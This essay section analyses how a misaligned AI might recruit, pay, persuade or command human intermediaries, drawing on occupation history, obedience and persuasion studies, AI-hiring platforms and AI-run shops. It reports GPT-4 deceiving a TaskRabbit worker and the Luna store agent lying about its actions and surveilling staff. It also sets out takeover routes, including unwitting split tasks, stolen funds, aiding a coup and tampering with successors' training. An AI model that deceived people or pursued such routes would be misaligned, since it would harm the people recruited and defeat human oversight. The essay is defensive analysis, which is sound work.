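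Robots have done worse as supervisors of boring work. Maj and his colleagues at SWPS University in Poland asked people to change the extensions of computer files. Under a human supervisor 75 per cent obeyed to the end, and under a robot 63 per cent. People working under the robot took 82 seconds per file, compared with 23 under the human, and finished 37 per cent fewer files. *Please continue, we need more data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) reported a wider gap with a similar task. In that study 86 per cent obeyed a human and 46 per cent a small humanoid robot, though the groups were again small. Fifty per cent obeyed a machine that looked like a computer server, so a human shape gave the robot no clear advantage.

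People supervised by a robot may therefore obey it but work slowly. This is the hidden action in the principal-agent problem, and a test that records only whether people pressed a switch cannot detect it.

A much larger experiment used a chatbot's name in place of a robot. Suri, Gächter and Kube (2026), in *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures*, showed 977 Americans a screen with 20 coins worth ten cents each. One coin disappeared every second, and participants kept whatever was left when they pressed a button. The rule was to wait for a signal before pressing it, which cost them $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it harmed no one. Among those who read that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, 64.3 per cent obeyed, compared with 63.9 per cent of those who read that another participant had. The sample is large enough to rule out a difference of more than about seven points. The rule also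 needed little authority, since most people obeyed it even when they read that it came from a stranger with no rank.

### AI as adviser and as agent

An adviser cannot give orders, but can give people an excuse. In *Corrupted by Algorithms* (2023), participants rolled a die in private and earned more for reporting a higher number. A fair die averages 3.5. People who received no advice reported an average of 3.98, so some were already cheating. Those who first read AI-written advice encouraging dishonesty reported an average of about 4.6, some 15 per cent more. Advice written by people had a similar effect.

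Telling participants that an AI had written the advice made no difference. AI-written advice to be honest did not make participants more honest, either in this experiment or in an earlier version of the research, *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (2021). The advice seems to have influenced people only when it favored what already paid them more. An adviser of this kind could make someone who stands to gain more willing to act dishonestly, but the experiment gives no reason to think it could persuade people to act against their own interests.

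Delegation reverses the roles, so that the person gives the instructions and the AI carries them out. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) let people hand a similar die-roll task to a machine. According to a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, about 95 per cent of people were honest when they did the task themselves, but only 12 to 16 per cent were when they could set the machine a goal somewhere between accuracy and profit. Setting a goal allowed them to get the machine to cheat without telling it to, much as a police chief can set a quota for arrests without asking how his men fill it.

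When Köbis and colleagues gave fully dishonest instructions to human agents and to AI language models, the models were far more likely to carry them out. Explicit prohibitions reduced the models' compliance but usually did not eliminate it. In July 1942, some Paris policemen warned families before the round-up. A ruler who replaced such policemen with compliant machines would face less of this kind of disobedience.

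### Persuasion

An AI that could change people's minds would need their obedience less. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested how well AI could persuade people. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average. The most persuasive set-up shifted opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. Among participants contacted again a month later, roughly 40 per cent of the original effect remained.

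The models persuaded mainly by including many factual claims in their replies, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the most persuasive set-up, about 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate, roughly twice the average rate. An AI that relied on this method would risk losing credibility with anyone who checked its claims.

Opinions about candidates can be harder to move. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris before the 2024 American election and moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland produced shifts of around ten points. Both teams used models that developers have since replaced, so current systems may do better. But participants were paid to stay and talk, and they only had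 to rate policies or candidates on a slider, which is much easier than breaking a law on a chatbot's behalf.

### An hour in the laboratory and four years in office

The official in the earlier invented example weighed his salary and the risk of prison against his shame and the chance of a later trial. In the laboratory, all of these except the shame are close to zero. The coin task put at most two dollars at stake. Grzyb and Dolinski paid participants about $20 and let them keep it if they left. They also screened out anyone who coped badly with stress and told participants at least three times that they could withdraw. Such experiments measure what people will do merely because someone asks. A real occupier might get more obedience because it can add threats and wages, or less because its victims are real, whereas those in the experiments are actors.

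Participants also had good reason to think that a university would not let anyone be badly hurt, but this trust may matter less than it seems. When Milgram moved his experiment from Yale to a shabby office in Bridgeport, 19 of 40 people still obeyed, compared with 26 of 40 in the matching version at Yale. Nick Haslam and colleagues found that the setting had no significant effect.

The university setting makes the studies of machines harder to interpret than the studies of people. Professors had put the robot in the room and written its script, and the rule attributed to ChatGPT appeared in the researchers' own instructions. Participants may have been obeying the scientists through the machine. To find out how much authority a machine has by itself, researchers would have to study it without an institution behind it, as when an AI system hires or directs people outside the laboratory.

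A single session is also too short to show how obedience changes. Milgram's 15-volt steps resemble the small steps by which an occupier's demands grow, but his participants had no night at home between steps to talk it over with their families. Belgian and French mayors changed course after more than two years, as the war turned and the labour drafts began. The mayors also had to consider what a court or their neighbours might do to them afterwards, whereas Milgram's participants met the learner at the end of the session and found him unharmed.

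## AI systems that already hire, direct or win over people

In 2026, AI systems with their own budgets advertised for staff, interviewed applicants and told people what to do, in ordinary shops and on a public website. People have taken orders from simpler management software for more than a decade, and some chatbot users have acted on a chatbot's behalf without pay. None of these cases was a controlled experiment, but the people involved had wages, customers or something like a friendship at stake. In most cases, a company or an individual had set up the system and remained the real employer.

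### The gig worker and the CAPTCHA

In the best-known early case, a non-profit called the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 before OpenAI released it in March 2023, to see whether the model could acquire resources and get round obstacles. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep software out. The worker asked, half joking, whether the client was a robot. The model answered that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

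The evaluators set the goal and a researcher operated the website for the model, so people were still in charge of the exchange. But the worker did not know about this arrangement and became an unwitting intermediary despite asking the right question.

### A marketplace for hiring people

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, turned this kind of exchange into a business. A person or an AI agent (a model that can use software and act over many steps) posts a task and sets a price, and people apply. The worker sends proof of the work, such as a photograph, and the site releases the payment. On Y Combinator's *RentAHuman* page, the founder, Alexander Liteplo, claims the site reached 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue within two weeks.

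Sign-ups are a poor measure of work done. Mehta and Deshkumar collected every public RentAHuman listing they could retrieve on one day in February (*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, 2026). YeckehZaare did the same in May and removed advertisements and other entries that were not really tasks (*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, 2026). The sign-up figures below are RentAHuman's own, as given by Mehta and Deshkumar, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) and the platform's home page, *Hire humans for any task*.

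| Date in 2026 | What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|---|
| February | Registered workers | 539,000 |
| 20 February | Public listings | 303 |
| 20 February | Listings marked completed | 37 |
| 31 May | Task listings | 779 |
| 31 May | Task listings already cancelled | 404 |
| July | Sign-ups | more than 776,000 |
| December | Worker profiles | more than 787,000 |

Even the 37 completed listings are doubtful, because 35 of them showed no position filled, and a requester could close a task without hiring anyone. One of the researchers tested a listing by following an Instagram page, as it asked, and sending a screenshot. Nobody accepted the application or paid. The home page advertises the number of profiles but not the number of finished tasks.

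It is also unclear how often an AI was the client. In February, 99 of the 303 listings had come through channels meant for software, and some accounts posted several listings within minutes. But people can use those channels too. In May, 676 of the 779 task listings were labelled as posted by a human and 72 as posted by an agent or bot, but nobody had verified the labels. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents".

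Publicity about AIs hiring people can mislead. In October a Hungarian artist, Peter Weiler, who wanted to try the site, paid someone $70 to stand in a Budapest square for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job". Holding such signs had become the typical job on the site, according to Futurism's *Liberation Day*. Another client paid someone €9 to walk in slow circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and film it. The worker took the job even though the listing gave no reason for it.

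WIRED reporter Reece Rogers had less success on the site. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* recounts how he offered to work for $5 an hour and heard from no agents. He then applied for jobs, and an agent called Adi offered him $110 to deliver flowers and marketing material to Anthropic's office for an AI start-up. When he hesitated, it sent him ten messages in 24 hours. He knew he was dealing with an AI, and its persistence put him off. Every task he tried turned out to be advertising for AI companies.

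### What workers could know about the client

In February, workers could not reliably tell who was hiring them, because all 99 listings from the software channels carried the label "human". But in May, almost a third of the task listings asked workers to prove their own identity.

YeckehZaare found that three-quarters of the listings labelled as posted by an agent required physical action, compared with 45 per cent of those labelled as posted by a human. More of the agent listings also included a request for photographs (57 per cent against 35). One would expect this of an employer without a body. It cannot visit the site to see whether the work was done, which makes the principal-agent problem acute, and a photograph is an easy way to check. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and YeckehZaare treats the differences as a hypothesis to test on new data.

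Some tasks could have served a purpose the worker would have rejected. Mehta and Deshkumar found requests to create batches of Gmail accounts for $12 to $15 each, and one to impersonate a software engineer in job interviews. Seven listings were for telephoning an organisation and sending the answers to an address where software would collect them. The listings do not show whether anyone made the calls or whether an AI came up with the tasks. The researchers could not rule out a human operator even behind the most automated accounts, and a person planning a fraud can use the site as easily as a misaligned AI can.

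Seven simple screening rules, applied after the fact, would have caught 51 abusive listings with one false alarm. They would be less effective against a plan split among several workers whose individual tasks look harmless. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that filters need to account for such combinations, and warns against generalising from early figures for one platform. JURIST notes that an agent on the site usually works for the company or developer that connected it.

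### Shops with an AI manager

Andon Labs, a start-up that studies AI safety, opened two businesses in April 2026 in which the AI's role was much clearer. For one, it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco and put an agent called Luna in charge, with $100,000, a payment card and a connection to the internet. Luna's instructions were to set up a profitable business there. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) describes how Luna chose the name, stock, prices and opening hours, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. Luna watched the shop through security cameras. *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (Axios, 2026) reports that human attendants greeted customers and restocked shelves.

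The other business was a café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona on a budget of $21,000. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona advertised for a barista, read the applications, interviewed people by telephone and made offers by itself. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) explains that the baristas received their instructions through Slack. They generally did as Mona asked and coped with its mistakes. When it ordered bread too late, for example, they took sandwiches off the menu.

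The first dismissal of an employee under Luna, in August, shows how much of this authority was the company's. Luna had written an attendance policy and then lost track of it. When one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna responded with warnings and extra training for months. Andon Labs eventually told it to look up its rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, said that a human manager would probably have acted much sooner.

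Andon Labs employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay, so an employee who ignored Luna would have had to answer to the company. Luna's role was closer to the emir's than to the British Resident's, because it gave the daily orders while Andon Labs kept the lease, the payroll and the final decision on dismissals. The staff's obedience therefore cannot show how people would treat an AI that had no company behind it.

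The company also had to supervise Luna, its AI store manager. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an incident summary written by an AI and not an official finding, reports that Luna made false statements about what it had done, surveilled employees and mistakenly tried to hire someone in Afghanistan.

Both businesses lost money. By mid-May the café had taken in $5,700 and spent more than $16,000, partly on 3,000 rubber gloves. In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. An AI that could not earn more than this would soon run out of money to pay intermediaries unless somebody else funded it. But Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and stronger models now exist, so these losses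 are weak evidence of what a newer agent could earn.

Andon Labs also gained attention from the project. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to market the company. That is a reason to discount talk of an AI boss, but people still applied for the jobs and did them.

### Software that assigns, scores and dismisses

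Far more people work under software that cannot hold a conversation. Delivery and taxi platforms use it to assign jobs, set pay and score performance, and warehouses use it to time their staff. In 2019 The Verge published documents showing that Amazon had fired about 300 people at one Baltimore warehouse in just over a year for working too slowly. Amazon's system tracked how fast each person worked and could generate warnings and dismissals automatically, though Amazon said managers could overrule it.

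Software can supervise workers closely with little effort, which no occupier could do with local officials. A warehouse system records every item a worker scans, whereas a German official in The Hague could not watch every Dutch clerk. Workers mostly comply because their income depends on it, but they also learn what the software can't detect. In *Working with Machines* (2015), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues interviewed Uber and Lyft drivers, who had seconds to accept a ride and risked losing their accounts if they refused too many. Some switched the app off in places where they did not want passengers, so that they would not have to refuse requests. In 2020 Bloomberg reported that Amazon delivery drivers near Chicago were hanging phones in trees beside a pick-up point, because the software offered jobs to the nearest phone and the trees were slightly closer than their cars.

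Such tricks exploit a fixed rule. A manager that could ask why a driver was always offline at the same corner would be harder to fool. But Luna could read records showing months of lateness and did very little about it.

The workers generally know that software is directing them and whose software it is. It is less clear whether a person at the company really decides anything. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court found that human involvement had been little more than symbolic in Uber's decisions to remove several drivers for alleged fraud. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work requires a human to make any decision to close a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law.

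### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default model in ChatGPT. Users campaigned to bring GPT-4o back under the slogan "keep4o", though nobody had paid or ordered them to. Many described the model as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), the backlash was so severe that OpenAI temporarily restored GPT-4o for paying users. OpenAI then announced that access for outside developers would end in February 2026.

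*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the campaign by theme. About 11 per cent concerned collective action and another 10 per cent concerned users' rights and the governance of AI. The largest group, 30 per cent, described people's experiences with the model or their distrust of OpenAI. Because a few committed users can write many posts, these figures do not show how many people took part.

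Users had reasons besides affection for protesting the loss of GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) quotes people who had built their work around the model and lost it without notice, and paying customers who objected to having no choice. "I want to be able to pick who I talk to," one wrote. Customers have campaigned for discontinued products before, but unusually, some of these users spoke of the product as a trusted colleague whom the company had taken away.

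These users knew that GPT-4o was an AI, and their complaints explain the campaign without assuming that the model planned it. They still sided with the model against OpenAI, and for a time they changed what the company did. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who regards this as a safety problem in itself, because a model tuned to people's emotions could lead them to resist its withdrawal. Pétain's reputation had a comparable effect among the families of his veterans, who received no orders from him. But OpenAI kept control of the servers, so the users could only persuade the company.

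### Acting at a chatbot's urging

In other cases a chatbot did encourage a particular action. On Christmas Day 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot companion on the app Replika, which responded approvingly when he told it he was an assassin. Police officers stopped him, and in 2023 a court sentenced him to nine years. He was psychotic and had thought about the attack before he downloaded the app, so the chatbot strengthened a plan he already had.

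In June 2025, Kashmir Hill of the New York Times reported that ChatGPT had persuaded a Manhattan accountant, Eugene Torres, that he was living in a false reality. When he challenged it, it claimed to have manipulated him and others, and urged him to expose this to OpenAI and the press, which he did. The idea of contacting them seems to have come from the chatbot. Other people had also written to journalists about what they said ChatGPT had revealed to them.

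Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (2025) collects examples of users who posted manifestos on behalf of a chatbot character, or text meant to call up the same character in other people's chats. Many believed they were helping a conscious being. Her examples come from public posts, which cannot show how far each user had steered the conversation, how common such behaviour is, or whether the model had a lasting aim. A chatbot without such an aim could produce much the same messages if it tended to agree with its user and continue the story.

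### Officials

The cases show that people will take paid instructions from an AI, sometimes knowingly and for very little money, and that some users will advocate for it without pay. No official in these cases used public authority on an AI's behalf against their own institution. The people involved were mostly shop staff, gig workers, drivers and private users.

The closest thing to official help came in Stockholm, where Mona obtained a permit for the café's outdoor seating. Whoever approved it was applying the city's rules to an ordinary request, and betrayed nobody. An AI can evidently get a routine decision from a public office by applying like anyone else. René Bousquet gave the Germans the use of a police force, which they could not have obtained through a routine application.

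## Could an AI recruit a comparable class of intermediaries?

An AI can run many copies of itself, so unlike Germany in 1940 it would seldom be short of clerks. Other jobs would vary in how many people they required, if any, and in how much those people had to know.

### The work that would still need people

| What intermediaries supplied | Example | Could an AI supply it in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
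| Local knowledge | Headmen who assessed taxes in Nigeria | Mostly, where someone has written it down |
| Clerical work | Dutch population registrars | Mostly |
| Physical labour | Railway workers | Only a small part |
| Policing | The Paris police in July 1942 | Surveillance, but few arrests |
| Legal authority | Japanese ministries that turned American orders into regulations | No |
| Legitimacy | Pétain and Hirohito | Hardly at all |

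AI agents can now read, sort and answer documents for hours without help, and some companies give them the same access to files and software as an employee. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), there is a significant chance that leading AI companies will eventually hand parts of their own research to a misaligned agent in this way. The agent could then tamper with the training of its successors without persuading any employee to help. An AI with the registrar's permissions could use the register without first winning over the registrar, which an occupier had to do.

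Some local knowledge exists only in people's heads. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee says he thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because textbooks do not record how to handle each machine. Ajeya Cotra, who works for the AI evaluation organisation METR, replies that companies will train AI on such knowledge because it is profitable, and that a more capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

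Physical labour is a bigger obstacle. Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, through work such as mining, chip-making and power generation. She can imagine this number falling to thousands, some of them unskilled people with cameras and earpieces who do what an AI tells them. Lee expects it to stay much higher because the work is scattered. If a robot can do all but 1 per cent of a job at a mine in Chile, someone still has to be at the mine to do the rest. Cotra argues that the number matters a great deal because, once thousands or hundreds of people are enough, an AI might find them among a few defectors or people it had coerced.

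Most of the tens of millions would not have to take an AI's side, though. A miner helps keep AI systems running by going to work, as the clerk in an occupied town hall helped keep the occupation running. An AI that left miners' wages and routines alone would get their labour without recruiting them. These workers could also stop the AI by striking, so their numbers are a safeguard, but only if they know that something is wrong.

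### Policing a large country

Wartime France had about 100,000 policemen for 40 million people, and Germany had 7,400 police of its own there. At the same ratios, an occupier of a country of 330 million would have 825,000 local police and about 61,000 of its own. An AI might manage without most of the 61,000, because software can read reports and watch cameras. But it could not replace the local police, who have to stop cars and search houses, without a large force of robots.

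An AI might not have to hire police officers, however. The United States already has roughly 800,000 state and local officers for slightly more than 330 million people. Germany got the use of the French police largely by bargaining with one man, René Bousquet, but American officers work for more than 17,000 separate agencies, so no single official could hand them over.

The French ratio is only a rough guide, because it describes the police that France happened to have, who also dealt with ordinary crime. If better surveillance let each officer do twice as much, an AI would still need more than 400,000 officers. But it might not want to govern people as closely as Germany did. If it only wanted them to leave its data centres alone, a much smaller guard might be enough.

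### Takeover with and without human helpers

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022), Holden Karnofsky imagines an AI that is no cleverer than people but can do any job a person could do remotely. He estimates that the computing power used to train it could run several hundred million copies for a year, equal to 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He thinks the AIs would still benefit from human allies, for instance to hold property for them, and could recruit them through deception, threats or sincere promises of better treatment later. *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that so many new desk workers would be useful outside certain sectors, or that anyone would know how to manage them, though its author still finds an AI takeover plausible.

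Human helpers hardly appear in the scenario that Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, considers most likely. His *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover* describes a world where AI systems already run factories, write most software and do most of the monitoring of other AI systems. An AI that rebels alone fails, because the others stop it or alert people. But if enough of them expect a revolt to succeed, each does better by joining. A civil service can empty in the same way once enough officials expect their colleagues to leave. Christiano puts the chance of outcomes like this in the tens of per cent, and expects clear experimental evidence beforehand if the danger is real.

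Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* argues that a takeover is more likely than not if companies race to build the most powerful models, current training methods scale far enough, and companies take only the most obvious precautions. She assumed the racing and the limited precautions for the sake of analysis and did not claim that either assumption was true. In January 2026 she added in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that AI systems might take over and keep control while still depending on people for key physical tasks. She thinks AI that could survive without any people will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty.

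In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe a process in which no AI has to recruit anyone or plan anything. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them as taxpayers, officials, soldiers and police, who can withhold their help. Governments funded by oil revenue depend less on their taxpayers and can be less responsive to them. If AI came to supply both revenue and security, governments would need very little from citizens. In this scenario, intermediaries lose their jobs rather than change sides, and so lose the power to refuse to cooperate.

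Sceptics expect people, institutions or other AIs to intervene before things go that far. Lee hopes people would not put up with taking orders through an earpiece. A reader commenting on *The Problem*, an essay about superhuman AI, argues that several years of roughly human-level AI would greatly change the world before stronger systems arrived. Some of those earlier systems might help guard against the later ones.

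Karnofsky replies that having many AIs creates no balance of power if they cooperate and share aims that people don't have. The disagreement depends largely on whether different companies' models would develop the same faults. Companies use similar training methods, which makes this more likely. But an AI with different aims from the others could gain by informing on them, and people could reward it for doing so.

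### What an AI could offer or threaten

AI agents have already hired people for odd jobs and shop work, but paying a police force would take far more money. At $100,000 a year each, 825,000 officers would cost $82.5 billion a year. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, told Dwarkesh Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) that an AI could steal money to hire people, much as North Korea steals to fund its government. He added that nobody could build a national army by stealing tens of billions. Germany and the United States made the countries they occupied pay most of the cost of occupation, but an AI could do the same only if it already had influence over a treasury.

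An AI would have less to offer an ambitious official than an occupier does, since it cannot appoint anyone to public office. It could affect careers where employers let software screen applicants or rate staff. An official might notice that he does better when he follows the software's suggestions, but a person would have to approve his promotion and could overrule the rating.

Fear worked for past occupiers because their soldiers could come to people's homes. An AI with enough data might single people out for punishment, but it would not control the area where they lived. A person it blackmailed could go to the police, but a mayor in occupied Kherson could not. Shulman also considers threats of mass destruction that might make whole governments give in. The AI would then not need to frighten any clerks, because their own ministers would give the orders.

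Some people would help out of conviction. Users have already campaigned to save a chatbot they were fond of, and others may come to believe that AI would govern better than people or deserves its freedom. Shulman suggests AIs could argue that they had no vote in choosing the officials who govern them. These helpers would be loyal and need little pay, but like the Paris fascists they would probably be few and widely mistrusted.

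Rivalry between people may give an AI its best chance to recruit them. Shulman imagines a rogue AI offering advanced knowledge to a country that has fallen behind in technology, in return for buildings and workers. The country's leaders might accept for fear that a rival would do so first. He compares this to the Spanish conquest of Mexico, in which most of the fighters who overthrew the Aztec empire were local people with grievances against it. Patel hoped that no government would be stupid enough to take such a deal. That isn't safe to assume, since the French right accepted a foreign occupier partly to defeat the left. But the French were dealing with a familiar kind of enemy, and an AI's offer might instead alarm both rivals enough to unite them.

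Many of Vichy's leaders cooperated because they expected Germany to win. Few officials today would think of an AI as a side that could win, but that could change quickly if AI systems were visibly running much of the economy and the armed forces. An AI's victory might also look more permanent than Germany's did. An official who thought the new rulers could never lose power would not fear being tried later for collaborating.

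Officials could also use the shield argument. Dutch officials said that a Nazi would replace them if they resigned, and an official today could say that a machine would. His claim would be more believable, because an employer can give a desk job to software much faster than Germany could find a competent Nazi to fill one. But his staying would also be less useful, because an official who is so easy to replace has little bargaining power. Bousquet could bargain with the Germans because they needed his men.

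### People who do not know whom they serve

Unlike an official under occupation, an unwitting intermediary considers only whether the pay is worth the effort. He would not stop if he heard that an AI had turned against its developers, because he would not connect the news with his own work.

The occupation archives contain no close match. German demands usually reached officials through a chain they could trace to the occupier. Dutch registrars had recorded people's religion before the war without knowing that this would help the Germans find Jews, but they were working for their own government, and Germany only inherited the records. An AI could set the tasks itself and choose them so that none looked suspicious.

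In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) compares an AI that recruits people for a crime to the planner in a heist film, who tells each specialist only what he needs to know. Through hiring sites, an AI agent can have people do physical tasks and report what they sense, such as whether the food a courier is carrying smells bad. Krook considers an agent that goes beyond a user's lawful instructions, an agent whose user is anonymous, and a team of agents that divides a user's crime among several hired people. In these cases, a worker's guilt probably depends on what he knew.

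The law would normally look next for the person who directed him, but here there may be no such person. In English law, even a few words of encouragement can make someone an accessory to a crime. Krook cites the example of a man who answers "oh goody" when he hears that someone intends to kill his wife. A chatbot could give the same answer, but no court could convict it, because it has no legal personality or guilty mind. Its developer and user may not have foreseen the crime.

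Krook wants to close this gap partly by holding users and hired workers strictly liable, without proof of intent, where the risk is common knowledge. This would give workers a reason to ask who their client is, but it could also punish people for honest mistakes. A worker with one small task can't easily discover the plan behind it. The hiring site has a better chance because it can compare many tasks and clients.

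An AI can also get less from people who do not know they are helping it. Such a worker has no reason to protect the AI, and if the police ask what he was doing, he will probably tell them. Hired strangers also lack public authority. An official who believes that an order comes from his own ministry is a more serious case, because he contributes his powers as well as his labour. He would obey out of loyalty to the state and, unlike the Paris policemen who warned families in 1942, would see no reason to warn anyone.

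### People who seize power with an AI's help

An AI might also find an intermediary who wants to rule. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that seizing power used to require many people's cooperation, and that AI could remove this need. They warn about AI systems loyal to a single leader, secret loyalties built into systems that other people use, and a small group's exclusive access to the most capable models. In the coups they describe, the AI obeys the people seizing power.

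A misaligned AI could help with such a coup for its own reasons. Most people would oppose the new ruler, so he could not safely ask them to check the system that had put him in power. He would depend on it to warn him of plots, run the administration and perhaps command the security forces. The AI could let him keep his title while it made more and more of the decisions. He would make its orders look lawful, as Pétain did for Germany, but without Pétain's popularity. He would also have a strong reason to hide any sign that he had lost control.

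The ruler could try to protect himself by using AI systems from different developers to watch one another, provided they did not share the same faults. If the AI remained obedient, the country would face a different disaster, rule by an ordinary dictator with unusually reliable staff. Still, an AI without legal authority might gain more from one ambitious head of government than from thousands of hired workers. Measures that make coups harder would therefore also deprive a misaligned AI of a useful partner.

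### Promises, refusals and exposure

People would have little reason to trust an AI's promises if it expected to replace them with robots. Germany and the United States wanted the populations they occupied to keep working, which gave even their most cynical officials a reason to keep some people content. An AI might lose that reason if robots could do the work. Someone who thinks he has a one-in-twenty chance of receiving a promised reward worth 100 should value the promise at only 5, half the salary in the earlier example of an official's choice. Governments can make more credible offers, such as money and immunity for people who report an AI's attempt to recruit them, because courts can enforce those offers.

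Weak promises have not always deterred collaborators. Hitler refused to promise the occupied countries anything and still found plenty of intermediaries. Shulman points out that the Spaniards' allies in Mexico helped to win the war and gradually became subjects themselves. An AI could also pay in advance or hand over immediately useful technology. Its weak promises should therefore deter people who hope for a secure place in the new order more than people who want cash or an immediate advantage over a rival.

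Officials might also refuse together, as Norway's teachers did. A sudden, open demand for obedience from an AI would be the kind most likely to provoke this, because every official would know that his colleagues had seen it too. A covert AI would avoid such a demand, however, and one with enough machines could ignore the refusal. It would also matter who refused, since a refusal by schoolteachers would be less of a problem for an AI than one by the engineers who run its power supply.

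Secrecy would be harder to keep as the number of helpers grew. Suppose each person who knows about a scheme has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposing it each year. With ten people, the chance of exposure within a year is 1 per cent. With a hundred it is nearly 10 per cent, and with a thousand it is 63 per cent. An AI therefore could not recruit anything like 825,000 policemen in secret. Unwitting helpers are safer because they have no secret to reveal, though each leaves a trail of messages and payments that an investigator could piece together.

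Exposing the scheme would probably end it, but the danger might remain. Karnofsky expects some warning signs but notes that people in civil wars and revolutions can go from peace to fighting very quickly once they see a chance of success. Christiano worries that if developers caught a model and only trained it not to repeat that behavior, it might learn to wait for a bigger opportunity, when they could not correct it.

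Once an AI had intermediaries, it might supervise them better than any past occupier did. In the earlier invented example, the occupier stopped at 3,000 supervisors for 300,000 officials and lost a tenth of their work. If each official had his own software supervisor, the loss would fall to a thousandth of their work under the same formula. This would remove much of the hidden action in the principal-agent problem, including the lost files and slow replies that officials have often used to resist.

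Monitoring by software would work less well outside the office. Software can check whether a clerk has processed a form, but it may not detect what a policeman says quietly at someone's front door unless he is wearing a microphone. Monitoring would also reveal little about hidden loyalty, since an official who plans to change sides can work perfectly until the day he does. An AI without robots would also have to trust other people to punish those it caught.

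### Instructions in advance

The Dutch instructions of 1937 told officials to stay in their posts as long as this served the population, which let almost anyone justify staying. Instructions for officials who might receive orders from an AI could avoid this mistake by naming specific acts. They could, for example, forbid officials to hand over control of weapons, cut off a court or disable the means of shutting an AI down unless a named person had confirmed the order face to face. An official would then only have to check for that confirmation, without judging whether his successor would be worse or whether an AI was behind the order.

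Such rules would work best if everyone knew about them, because an official is more likely to refuse an unconfirmed order if he expects his colleagues to refuse it too. The government could also promise to keep paying people who refused in good faith, and to treat leniently anyone who reported his own mistake early. Without the promise of leniency, an official who had helped an AI by accident would have a reason to hide it, and the AI could use the secret against him. The rules should not interrupt hospitals, water or electricity, because people need these whoever is giving the orders.

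Confirming orders also takes time, which a government may not have during an attack. An official who disliked an elected government's policy could use the rules as an excuse to disobey, by claiming to suspect that an AI was behind the order. It would therefore have to be easy to reach the people who confirm orders but hard to replace them all at once, and courts would have to review refusals quickly.

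Such instructions protect best against forged orders and secret approaches. They would protect less against a head of government who seized power with an AI's help, since he might appoint the people who confirm his orders. They would hardly affect the gradual process that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which lawful governments replace officials with AI one office at a time. Rules for when officials should refuse orders have no effect in a ministry without officials, so a government that wanted to keep this safeguard would have to keep people in some posts that machines could fill more cheaply.
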